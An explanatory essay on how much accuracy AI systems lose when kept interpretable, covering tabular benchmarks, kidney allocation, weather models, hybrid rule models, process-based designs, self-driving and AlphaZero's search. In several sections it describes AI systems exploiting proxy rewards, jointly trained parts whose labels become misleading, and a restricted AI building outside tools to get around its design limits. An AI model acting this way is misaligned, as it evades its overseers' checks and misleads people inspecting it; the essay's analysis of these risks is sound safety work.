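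*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) found a larger gap. On eight real classification datasets, including diabetes, heart disease, spam and wine quality, four kinds of opaque model had an average AUC of 0.917. A model that adds up one smooth curve per column reached 0.900, and a linear model 0.883. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the 1.7-point gap between the opaque models and the sum of curves to interactions, where the effect of one column depends on another, which separate curves cannot represent. EBM's smaller deficit fits this explanation, since it includes interactions between some pairs of columns, though the two studies used different data. The best opaque model for each dataset would presumably be further ahead, since 0.917 is an average over all four kinds.

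Selbæk and Hammer say that their results tend to count against Rudin's view. They built a predictor from the explanations that SHAP, a widely used method, gave for the opaque models. It scored 0.895, almost as high as the directly trained curves. One could therefore keep the opaque model's accuracy and still learn nearly as much from its explanations. But the predictor accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the opaque models' outputs, so the explanations could still be substantially unfaithful, which is Rudin's concern.

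Newer neural networks may widen the gap between transparent and opaque models. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems and could not make any. The same year, the developers of TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, reported that it beat well-tuned boosted trees in seconds on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The two studies above compared transparent models only with boosted trees and older kinds of network. If TabPFN's advantage holds on their datasets, the gaps they reported are smaller than the current ones. Rudin's claim covers only noisy problems, however, while benchmark averages also include fairly clean tables.

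### Where the errors fall in kidney allocation

A hospital can't tell from an average gap which decisions get worse. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) examined this for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate while they are offered to one candidate after another on the standard waiting list. Coordinators can offer a kidney out of sequence, but they then pass over people with higher priority. The paper's models predict whether a candidate will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers.

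Their system uses two readable models, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a larger collection of trees. Each rule has a 99% confidence range for the probability of early acceptance. The researchers treated bypassing the waiting list needlessly as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence, so the dividing line is a probability of two thirds. A readable model makes a recommendation only if its whole range lies on one side of that line. If the two models disagree or neither makes a recommendation, the case goes to XGBoost, which stands in for a human reviewer.

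In a test on 21,574 kidneys, rules made 93.5% of the decisions. The system's accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher. For the 79.4% of kidneys on which both readable models made the same recommendation, the increase was only 4.8%. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% on which only one of the two was confident enough to make a recommendation. These were mostly kidneys of middling quality, and XGBoost's accuracy on them was also low, at about 65%.

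Sending those uncertain kidneys to XGBoost as well would cut the extra cost to around 3%, and rules would still decide almost four cases in five. The 9.1% therefore partly reflects which cases the researchers chose to send to XGBoost. It also doesn't measure the extra cost of using rules for every case, because XGBoost already handled the 6.5% that the rules couldn't settle.

A small percentage difference can still matter a great deal. Of 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone unused, the system would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the extra 159 would have led to a successful transplant, because the models predict whether a kidney will be accepted, not how the patient does afterwards.

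The historical decisions may also be poor ones to imitate. Rules can be checked against medical research, which nobody could do with thousands of trees at once, and accuracy on past data doesn't capture this advantage. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 rules with the research. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for review and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can still work well. This was a trial run, and doctors have yet to confirm the findings.

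### Expert labour as a cost

Another reply to Rudin is that readable models are accurate only because skilled people put more work into them, so using them means spending more on wages instead of losing accuracy. Rudin largely accepts that this extra work is needed. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in a given field, choose meaningful features and solve a harder optimisation problem. With clean and complete data, an opaque method is much easier to use, and many organisations have nobody trained to do anything else. One of her medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers, before a program helped.

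Her answer is that analysts' time costs little compared with the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. That is plausible for a bail score that will affect thousands of people, but less so for a shop's product recommendations. It also holds only if whoever pays the analysts would bear the harm, and often they wouldn't.

Computing time is a small part of the effort needed to make transparent models competitive. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, EBM took 21 seconds to tune and RuleFit took about two minutes, compared with eight seconds for LightGBM. These times don't include human work.

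A readable model can also save labour once it is in use. People type in the answers for COMPAS, and Rudin points out that with over 130 entries and a 1% error rate per entry, more than half of all forms would contain a mistake. A three-rule model needs only age, sex and criminal record. In the kidney study, reviewers could check 113 rules instead of thousands of individual organs. But readable output also creates work, as Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Transparent AI*. A bank that gives loan officers an AI recommendation with reasons has to train them to weigh those reasons, add a step to the approval process and record how the reasons affected each decision.

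The labour cost counts most against a transparent approach to general AI. Experts who have built a readable credit model must repeat most of the work to build one for kidneys, whereas a company that trains one large language model can sell it for thousands of different tasks. Even if the readable models did better in every comparison, the opaque one could still cost less overall.

### Vision and language

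Readable systems were also less accurate than opaque ones in vision and language, a history Sutton recounts in "The Bitter Lesson". In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A deep network from the University of Toronto missed the right category with all five of its guesses for 15.3% of the photographs. The next-best entry, which relied on features that people had designed, missed 26.2%.

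The same thing happened in machine translation in 2016. Google's older system used a table of phrases and their likely translations, along with a separate component that scored how fluent the result was. A person could look up the entry behind a strange translation. Google replaced this system with a single network trained end to end, and reported that human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average in a test on simple sentences. Both older systems involved some learning, but they had separate parts with separate jobs, and people could inspect how those parts fit together.

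For vision, Rudin proposes a different kind of readability, based on how bird experts explain themselves. Her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But the developers attached this comparison layer to the end of an ordinary deep network, and training decides which image parts count as similar. A person can see that the system matched one throat with another, but not what made the two alike. The restriction on opaque learning has hardly begun to bite on such a system. (Attempts to build language models that are readable all the way through face the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

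### Weather forecasting

Weather is an intermediate case, because people know the physics but can't compute all of it. A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion and heat to calculate how conditions change over time. For clouds and other things smaller than a grid cell, it relies on approximations that scientists wrote. A fully learned model has no such equations and instead learns from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one.

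Learned weather models quickly became accurate. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model was more accurate than the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, while the conventional model needs a supercomputer. ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than physics-based models on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. However, AIFS uses a grid about three times as coarse, so the energy comparison is between forecasts with different levels of detail.

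ECMWF kept its physics-based system running alongside AIFS, the learned model, which depends on it. AIFS was trained on a record of past weather made by combining observations with a physics-based model, and each forecast starts from an estimate of current conditions made the same way. Stockfish's first network similarly depended on the written rules, which supplied its training targets.

NeuralGCM, a hybrid system that Google researchers published in 2024, keeps the equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network for processes too small for the grid to resolve. Its developers reported that it was competitive with the best fully learned models for forecasts of one to ten days, and with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for up to 15 days, while using orders of magnitude less computation than conventional models. By these measures, keeping the equations did little harm to performance.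 But the developers trained the network end to end, through the equations, so NeuralGCM is far from a process-based system. It also failed to extrapolate to climates very different from today's, where one might have hoped the physics would help.

The equations are also less transparent in use than on paper. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite the philosopher Eric Winsberg's view that people who build climate models don't always understand which features make them succeed or fail. In their own field, they are most troubled by the opacity of physics simulations of hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They think astronomers can rely on opaque learned methods where other methods independently check the results. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the actual weather every day, so they give up less by using a model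 they can't interpret.

### When to expect a small gap

Of the features that help transparent models match opaque ones, noise in the outcome has the clearest theoretical explanation. If nobody could predict the result much better than current models do, a more complex model can gain little accuracy. Meaningful inputs help because people have already defined the kind of features that the early layers of a vision network would otherwise have to learn. The gap also tends to be small when columns affect the outcome separately or in pairs, as the results for EBM and the additive curves suggest. Small datasets favour simple models too. On three medical tables with between 155 and 768 patients, the better version of Krishnamoorthy's method beat every competitor by 0.5 to 1 point, although choosing the better version after the test slightly overstates its advantage.

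A hospital risk score may have all of these features, but writing software or holding a conversation has almost none, because the inputs are raw text, the meaning of a word can depend on many others, and large amounts of training data are available. Much of a general AI system's work would be of this kind, so a one-point gap on medical tables is poor evidence of how much the restriction would reduce its performance on such work. Known equations can partly make up for raw or complicated inputs, as in weather forecasting, but nobody has such equations for language.

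Developers who are unsure about a new task can use the test Semenova and colleagues suggest, which is to see whether several very different algorithms perform alike. They should also check whether the shared score is good. On one of Krishnamoorthy's artificial datasets, all six models scored between 0.50 and 0.52, barely better than guessing. The answer depended on a parity rule over two groups of three columns, which a person who knew it could have written in one line.

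## The view that opacity can be confined to parts of a system

In the kidney study, readable rules settled most cases and an opaque model handled the rest. People who hold the third view want to build far more capable AI in a similar way, by limiting how large the opaque parts are, what jobs they do or how freely they can act. This could keep much of the performance gained from learning, but only if developers resist training all the parts together to improve the final score.

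### Rules for easy cases, a black box for hard ones

A model that divides its cases in this way is called a *hybrid interpretable model*. It combines a readable model s, an opaque model c and a region Ω of cases that the readable model handles:

prediction(x) = s(x) if x is in Ω, and c(x) otherwise

A model's transparency is the share of cases that fall in Ω, the set of cases that the black box does not decide. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), users choose this share according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

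*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) describes one such model, built from the Broward County records on reoffending. Its rules predict no new offence for people aged 30 or over with at most three previous crimes, and a new offence for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees, makes the predictions for everyone else. The rules covered 42.7% of the test cases. The combined model was right 68.1% of the time, more often than the forest alone.

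Ferry and colleagues found the rules with an adapted version of CORELS, the program behind Rudin's three-rule model. The analyst sets the minimum share of cases the rules must cover, and the program searches for the list that meets it with the fewest errors and rules. If the black box is trained first, the rules can take over cases it gets wrong. When the rules come first, the black box's training gives more weight to the cases they don't cover. In the main rules-first tests, a mistake on one of these cases counted about 2.7 times as much as a mistake on a covered case.

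On two datasets, about income and employment, the rules could handle roughly 70% of cases while the whole system stayed as accurate as the black box. One employment model did this with six rules. The rules made more errors when forced to cover more cases. On the reoffending data, giving the rules some intermediate shares of the cases produced better results than using the black box alone. Ferry and colleagues explain theoretically that giving part of the work to a simple model can help because a complex one is more likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Their proof assumes that a perfect hybrid exists, and they warn against using it to predict the best share in practice.

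These results are encouraging, but they come from tabular data, where readable models do nearly as well as opaque ones anyway. The share also counts every case equally. If a coding assistant handled the easiest 70% of requests with rules, the other 30% could still include most of the work that customers pay for.

Hybrids may also send people from some demographic groups to the black box more often than others. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, retrained four kinds of hybrid on a thousand resampled versions of each dataset. In some models, the rules decided nearly every case from one demographic group and the black box decided nearly every case from another. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of cases. With one method, African-American defendants generally got decisions from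 the rules less often than other groups. Equally accurate models also differed in which individuals the rules covered. When the researchers capped the gap between groups at five percentage points during training, it shrank on new data as well, with little loss of accuracy. Developers therefore seem able to reduce these gaps, at least on these datasets, but they have to check for them.

### Process-based systems

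Ought, a nonprofit research lab, proposed confining opacity by dividing up the reasoning. Developers usually adjust an AI system until its results are good. In a process-based system, people instead rely on understanding what each step is for and why the steps should work together. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they had this kind of understanding, although they had never seen a similar telescope do it.

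Ought's main example is a review of scientific literature. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements could proceed like this:

1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, what benefit, and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. Ask of each paper whether it studied a similar question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
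4. Discard every paper that fails any of these tests.
5. If any papers remain, combine them into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Ought admits that this is far from a great process, but a person can do or judge each step without knowing how the review will end. A network could learn to recognise randomised trials from people's examples, without feedback on whether the final advice helped anyone. For a harder question, the system could work out the steps itself, since people can also demonstrate and check how to divide up a task.

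The networks that carry out the steps remain opaque. Ought limits them by giving each a small job and judging it only on that job. Ought also wants to limit how much unreadable computation and memory each component can use, so that the component has little room to build up extensive knowledge that people can't see.

A fairly small change in how such a system is trained can mean that its opacity is no longer confined to the parts. To answer questions, developers could train one network to write search queries, another to pick out relevant passages and a third to summarise them, each from human examples. OpenAI's WebGPT followed similar steps, but Ought points out that it learned its search strategy from ratings of the final answers. The queries would still look ordinary to an observer, but training would have favoured them because they led to highly rated answers, rather than because they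 resembled human examples.

Ought also sees a competitive advantage in its approach. Developers can't train a system on a policy's thirty-year effects without waiting thirty years for the results. If they want to train for the outcome sooner, they must use a stand-in, such as how convincing the advice sounds, and the system may learn to exploit it. This argument is good when applied to policy advice and long-range forecasting, but weaker for programming, where developers can run the code and see the result within seconds. Ought doesn't report a test of how well process-based systems perform on either kind of task.

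### Services, known algorithms and emulated thinking

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services and objected to picturing it as a single mind pursuing its own goals. Each service performs some task, which can include developing better services. Ought places this between its two categories, because each service has a clear role but developers train it on results. Drexler's scheme limits a service's task but not its internal opacity, so a translation service could contain an enormous network and still fit.

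Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model still described AI development quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he expected. A single language model can now translate, write code and give legal advice. When a company sells it as a translation service, the instructions and surrounding software limit it to that role, but the network keeps all its other abilities. This makes Drexler's scheme easy to adopt, but it also makes the limit weaker than it would be for a network that could only translate.

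Yudkowsky, of MIRI, described an AI that developers build from known algorithms and that doesn't extensively modify or improve itself. Its power might come from a very large computing cluster running something like deep learning, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. The parameters those algorithms learn could still be opaque, but the system couldn't redesign itself into something its builders no longer recognise.

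The restricted system would lose whatever capability self-improvement would have added. Yudkowsky's account leaves that amount unknown, since it depends on how much a system can gain by modifying itself and how early. If the gains are large and come early, the restricted system might be unable to beat unrestricted ones with any reasonable amount of effort. This was one reason MIRI did not confine its research to restricted designs. Forbidding self-modification may also not work, because a restricted AI might build outside tools to get around its own design. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic in a way their brains don't.

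The London company Conjecture goes furthest in trying to reduce the opaque part. Its *Cognitive Emulation* proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", and uses "Magic" for any computation that works without people knowing how. Conjecture accepts that many useful functions will need some Magic, but wants developers to use as little as possible and record where it is and why. The approach is modelled on the programming language Rust, which checks memory safety by default and requires programmers to mark any section that needs an exception as "unsafe".

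Conjecture also wants to keep the system's abilities within a roughly human range, so that replacing the people in any procedure with the system wouldn't change the procedure's behaviour very much. This limit could reduce competitiveness even if the engineering went perfectly, because a rival could sell a system without it. Conjecture acknowledges that its path to general AI is slower, and compares the difference to that between AlphaZero and Deep Blue. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero. Sutton uses similar history to argue against building in human knowledge.

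Conjecture later proposed, in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), using short, readable programs to extend what language models can do, and eventually changing how the models themselves learn. Leahy and Alfour would like to train an "empty" language model on patterns without facts, then add facts one at a time and check what the model infers from each. This would make the opaque part much easier to keep track of, but they say it is too expensive for Conjecture to pursue. The company instead works on adding knowledge to existing models, whose contents nobody fully knows.

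Outsiders can't check how well cognitive emulation works, because Conjecture withheld most technical details to avoid helping companies racing to build powerful AI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that people would have to take the system's safety on trust, much as they do with black-box models. Other developers might also copy a successful architecture and leave out the precautions, which would put the safe version at a competitive disadvantage.

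### How the parts lose their meaning

All these proposals face an objection that Ought raises against its own. Developers who have divided a system into meaningful parts could almost always improve any given score by training the parts together.

Joint training can start from the separately trained parts and keep only the changes that raise the system's final score, so its best result is at least as good as that of separate training. The two results would be equal only if the parameters that best suit each part's separate role also gave the best final score.

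In the literature review example, suppose users rate the final summaries and prefer confident ones. Joint training might then teach the screening network to let through badly run trials with striking results. The network's output would still be labelled "randomised trial, low risk of bias", but it would now mean something closer to "users will like a summary that includes this". Anyone who inspected the system by reading the labels would be misled. Networks with named parts can have this problem from the start. MuZero has a part that looks like a model of the world, but Ought notes that this part need not describe the world in a way people can interpret, because MuZero's developers trained all the parts together.

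This argument for training the parts together applies only to the score developers train on. A jointly trained system can do worse on new cases, or on qualities the score doesn't measure. Still, customers often choose products by a measurable score, and Ought expects strong pressure to optimise most software for one. It concedes that structured systems in vision and language became much worse than end-to-end ones, and that nobody knows how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks.

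Ought thinks an advanced process-based system might protect its own structure. One component could propose changing some parameters because tests show that the change improves results. Another would review the proposal and its reasons, and reject it because the parts would no longer have clear roles. Ought admits that this works only within a single system, and only if there is a fairly sharp line between parts with clear roles and parts without them.

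Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, doubted that Ought's mechanism would survive in practice. A reviewer that enforced the rule would protect the structure, but he saw no reason for the system's maintainers to install one when they would be under strong pressure to improve the final result. They could also remove it later if a competitor pulled ahead. The mechanism might therefore stop a system from drifting by accident, but it does little to stop owners from giving up the structure for a higher score.

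Vendrov thought process-based systems had a better chance of winning through specialisation. A robot arm could use one network that turns camera images directly into movements, or it could combine a general vision network and a general movement network that exchange descriptions of objects. If a single-purpose network costs $10 million to train and each general one costs $20 million, the two general networks cost four times as much for one arm. But their makers can reuse them for other kinds of arm, so they are cheaper in total from the fifth kind onwards. The advantage is smaller if running the networks costs more than training them.

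Reuse gives companies a reason to keep parts separate even if they don't care about safety. But reusable parts only need to fit together, and they could do so by exchanging long lists of numbers that no person can interpret. The reusable part can also be very large. Vendrov's example was language processing, where few but the largest organisations trained models from scratch. He wasn't sure whether an adapted model would be as safe as a process-based system. He gave another commercial reason for caution: a system trained only for its outcome may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

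### The cost of judging each step

Another way to limit an opaque system is to restrict what training rewards, without restricting how the system thinks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined a version of this in 2023 that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. The AI thinks in isolation, perhaps for hours, then proposes one step, such as sending an email. People rate how good a sample of these proposals look, without waiting to see what they lead to. Training uses only those ratings, so it can't reward a step for succeeding through a trick that nobody noticed.

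Byrnes agreed that this would remove one source of dangerous behaviour, but expected the alignment tax to be very high for AI powerful enough to transform society. He thought it might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time. In his central example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent question, but a reviewer can't tell without knowing the design, some metallurgy and what the project has already settled. Because the AI learns only from reviewers' ratings, they have to distinguish the one useful question from a thousand others that sound equally sensible. Byrnes thought they would have to redo much of the project to do so.

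He expected similar trouble with steps meant to find something out, because people often can't explain in advance why a line of inquiry looks promising. Some good moves also have reasons that no reviewer would recognise. In the second game of a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo chose a 37th move that experts at first found very strange. A system that learned only from their approval would probably have learned to avoid it.

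Byrnes had some reservations about these views. He assumed a particular design for future AI, based on reinforcement learning, and worried that his objections had good answers he hadn't found. Reviewers could also use AI to help them. He noted that Ought's proposal differs by limiting how much opaque thinking happens within each step. That made him less worried about hidden plans but more doubtful that the system could do much useful work.

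The disagreement depends largely on whether people can divide long tasks into short ones that make sense separately. If a page of context were enough to judge the question about the bolts, a reviewer wouldn't need to repeat the project, and the loss of competitiveness might be modest. If the relevant knowledge is spread over months of work, a short step will either lack knowledge it needs or depend on knowledge the reviewer doesn't have. A literature review divides fairly well because scientists already write each study to stand on its own, but an aeroplane design probably divides less well.

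### Automated driving

Self-driving cars are a commercial test of these arguments, because companies have had years and billions of dollars to decide whether to keep the traditional design of separate modules. One module finds the cars and pedestrians, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a route between them. Engineers can read what passes from one module to the next, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds.

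Tesla has moved furthest from confining opacity to parts of a system. According to its release notes, version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code with a single end-to-end network for city streets. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained that training signals run from the driving controls back to the sensors. One reason he gave for this design was that a fixed interface between parts of the system loses information. For example, a car may need to tell whether birds on the road are about to cross or want to stay there, which is hard to express in a list of objects and speeds. Tesla's network can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, but its driving decisions are still learned.

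Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, combines opaque learning with parts that are easier to inspect. In December 2025 it described a large model whose components exchange learned numerical representations and can be trained together, end to end. The model also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo uses to check and simulate its driving. Much of this system is opaque if opacity is measured by end-to-end training, but a separate validation layer in the car makes the final check on the route that the learned part proposes.

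Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, argues most openly for keeping separate components. In 2024 it described its design as a compound AI system and warned that a network trained on human driving may copy common mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs. In January 2026 it presented an additional vision-language model that advises the planner about unusual scenes but doesn't control the car.

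Mobileye also uses written safety rules, which show what a transparent component can do next to an opaque one. Its researchers published a formula for the smallest safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during a reaction time ρ and then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 83 metres. Anyone can dispute those numbers or check that the planner obeys them. But the distance and speed come from perception, which relies on learned networks, so the formula can't keep the car away from a lorry that those networks miss.

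Waymo has by far the longest published record of driving without a human driver. A 2025 study by its own researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars, and started offering some rides without them in January 2026. Mobileye's carmaker partners were still preparing driverless services then.

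In October 2025 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because it could let them drive past stopped school buses. A validation layer evidently doesn't catch every breach of a traffic rule, even when the rule is simple enough to state in a sentence.

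This record can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the two companies differ in other ways. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, while Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving almost anywhere but have to supervise it. Tesla also kept many details of its crash reports confidential in 2025. Even Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to compare deaths. At the 2023 American rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average fewer than one death over that distance.

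Readable intermediate outputs and a separate safety check did not prevent Waymo from reaching driverless service at scale before Tesla. This doesn't show that they helped or that they cost little, since Waymo also spent heavily on sensors and maps. Both companies have come to rely more on joint training, as one would expect from Ought's objection. Waymo's reasons for not relying on a single unchecked network may be partly commercial. Serious crashes are so rare that a company can't quickly test whether a change to the network has made them less common, and it could lose a licence after one bad crash. Readable checks are worth more under those conditions than in a product whose mistakes are frequent but do little harm.

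### Language-model agents

Current language-model agents also consist of an opaque model inside readable software. The software, often called a harness, sends the model a task and a list of tools it may use. The model outputs text that may include a command, such as one to open a file. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model for the next step. Programmers can read the software, record every command and block the ones they don't want. But the model's output still determines almost everything about how the task is done.

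The software around a model can make a large difference to its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive, game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models. The model scored 99.9% with another of the foundation's harnesses, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. Both results came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the set-up around the model rather than from months of further training.

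Much of a system's performance can depend on the harness around the model, which is encouraging for someone who wants to confine opacity. But managing a model's information is different from reasoning in its place. The harness can preserve an earlier observation that the model would otherwise have lost, but the model still has to work out what the observation implies about the rules of the game. People who read every line of the harness would know what the model was given and which moves it made, but not how it got from one to the other. A harness that also carried forward material people couldn't read could raise the score while allowing longer stretches of opaque reasoning.

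## How much of AlphaZero's strength comes from search and how much from learning

AlphaZero, like a language-model agent, is an opaque network inside software that people can read. Its parts are easier to study separately than an agent's, because researchers can switch off the search and have the network play alone against the full system. DeepMind first built the system for Go, as AlphaGo Zero, and then extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

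### How the program chooses a move

AlphaZero's network has two outputs. Given a position, the *policy* output assigns a probability to every legal move, and the *value* output estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). DeepMind's earlier Go programs used a separate network for each.

Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. It builds a tree whose branches are moves and stores three main numbers for each move: the probability P from the network, the number of visits so far, N, and the average value Q of the positions reached through that move. Each round of the search, or simulation, starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score according to a rule set out by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

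score = Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N)

The constant c controls how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely visited.

Suppose c is 2 and three moves have had 100 visits between them:

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Second term | Score |
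|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 35 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The next simulation follows C. It has the lowest probability and the lowest average, but five visits are too few to rule it out.

A simulation stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, producing a probability for each possible move and a single value for the position. The program then goes back up the path, adds one visit to each move on it and recalculates each average, reversing the value's sign at every other level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the new position is worth −0.2 to the player choosing between A, B and C, the average for C falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and its score falls to about 0.34, so the next simulation follows B. When time runs out, the program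 plays the move with the most visits.

A person can read nearly all of this procedure, including the rules of the game, the selection formula, the averages and the visit counts, and could redo the arithmetic above by hand. Only the probabilities and the values come from the network. A person can see that C lost favour because a position below it received −0.2, but not why the network assigned that value.

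### How the search trains the network

Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are close to random play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the program plays both sides, running 800 simulations before each move. Every position then yields two targets. One is π, the share of visits that each move received. The other is z, the final result of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

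loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities p that differ from the search's visit shares. The third penalises large parameters.

Suppose the 800 simulations in the example end with 200 visits to A, 560 to B and 40 to C. The visit shares are then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, while the network had suggested 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the network predicted a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64 and the second about 1.09. The second term would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares, so training moves probability from A towards B. In similar positions later, the search starts out favouring B and can spend its visits examining the moves that follow it.

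Search therefore improves on the network's guesses, and the network learns to make the improved guesses without searching. Stockfish's first network learned in a similar way from a search that used hand-written rules, but AlphaZero repeats the cycle, searching again with the improved network. Training for chess took 44 million games and about nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to play the games and only 64 newer ones to train the network, so most of the training hardware was running searches.

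### The network without its search

AlphaGo Zero's developers tested the fully trained program in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. The complete program, running on four TPUs, had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network without search, which played the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055.

If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score is

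1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives 76%, close to the 75% that the Go paper quotes. (The AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would give only 62%.) AlphaGo Zero's lead of 2,130 points implies that the bare network would take about one point in 211,000 games. Nobody played anything like that many games, and ratings this far apart depend on results against players in between, so the number mainly means that the network would practically never win.

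The bare network was nevertheless a strong player. It was rated 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which implies it would win about 37% of games between them. AlphaGo Fan used a search on 176 graphics processors, while the bare network did not look ahead. Earlier Go programs that combined Monte Carlo tree search with hand-written features had reached only strong amateur level. In Go, a good network without search was therefore much better than a search guided by human knowledge.

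### Chess without search

The most useful comparison for chess is a tournament reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Each pair of the 11 players played 400 games, using a range of standard openings. The players included AlphaZero, Leela, Stockfish 16 and Transformers that the researchers had trained to play without search.

| Player | Search during the game | Rating |
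|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output only | None | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, value output only | Looks at the position after each legal move | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2,470 |
| Leela, policy output only | None | 2,292 |
| Leela, value output only | Looks at the position after each legal move | 2,418 |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2,858 |
| Largest Transformer | None, but scores each legal move | 2,299 |
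| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2,935 |

Without search, AlphaZero's policy output would score about 2% of the points against the full program, and its value output about 6%. The value output does better partly because using it to choose a move amounts to a search one move deep. The program tries every legal move, usually around 30, and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off.

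These gaps probably understate what search adds to AlphaZero at full strength. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second for a minute before each move, or nearly five million in total, compared with 400 simulations here. AlphaGo Zero could probably run around 20,000 simulations in its five seconds, judging by the speed of a smaller version, so the Go and chess gaps aren't directly comparable. Ruoss and colleagues also warn that their players differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

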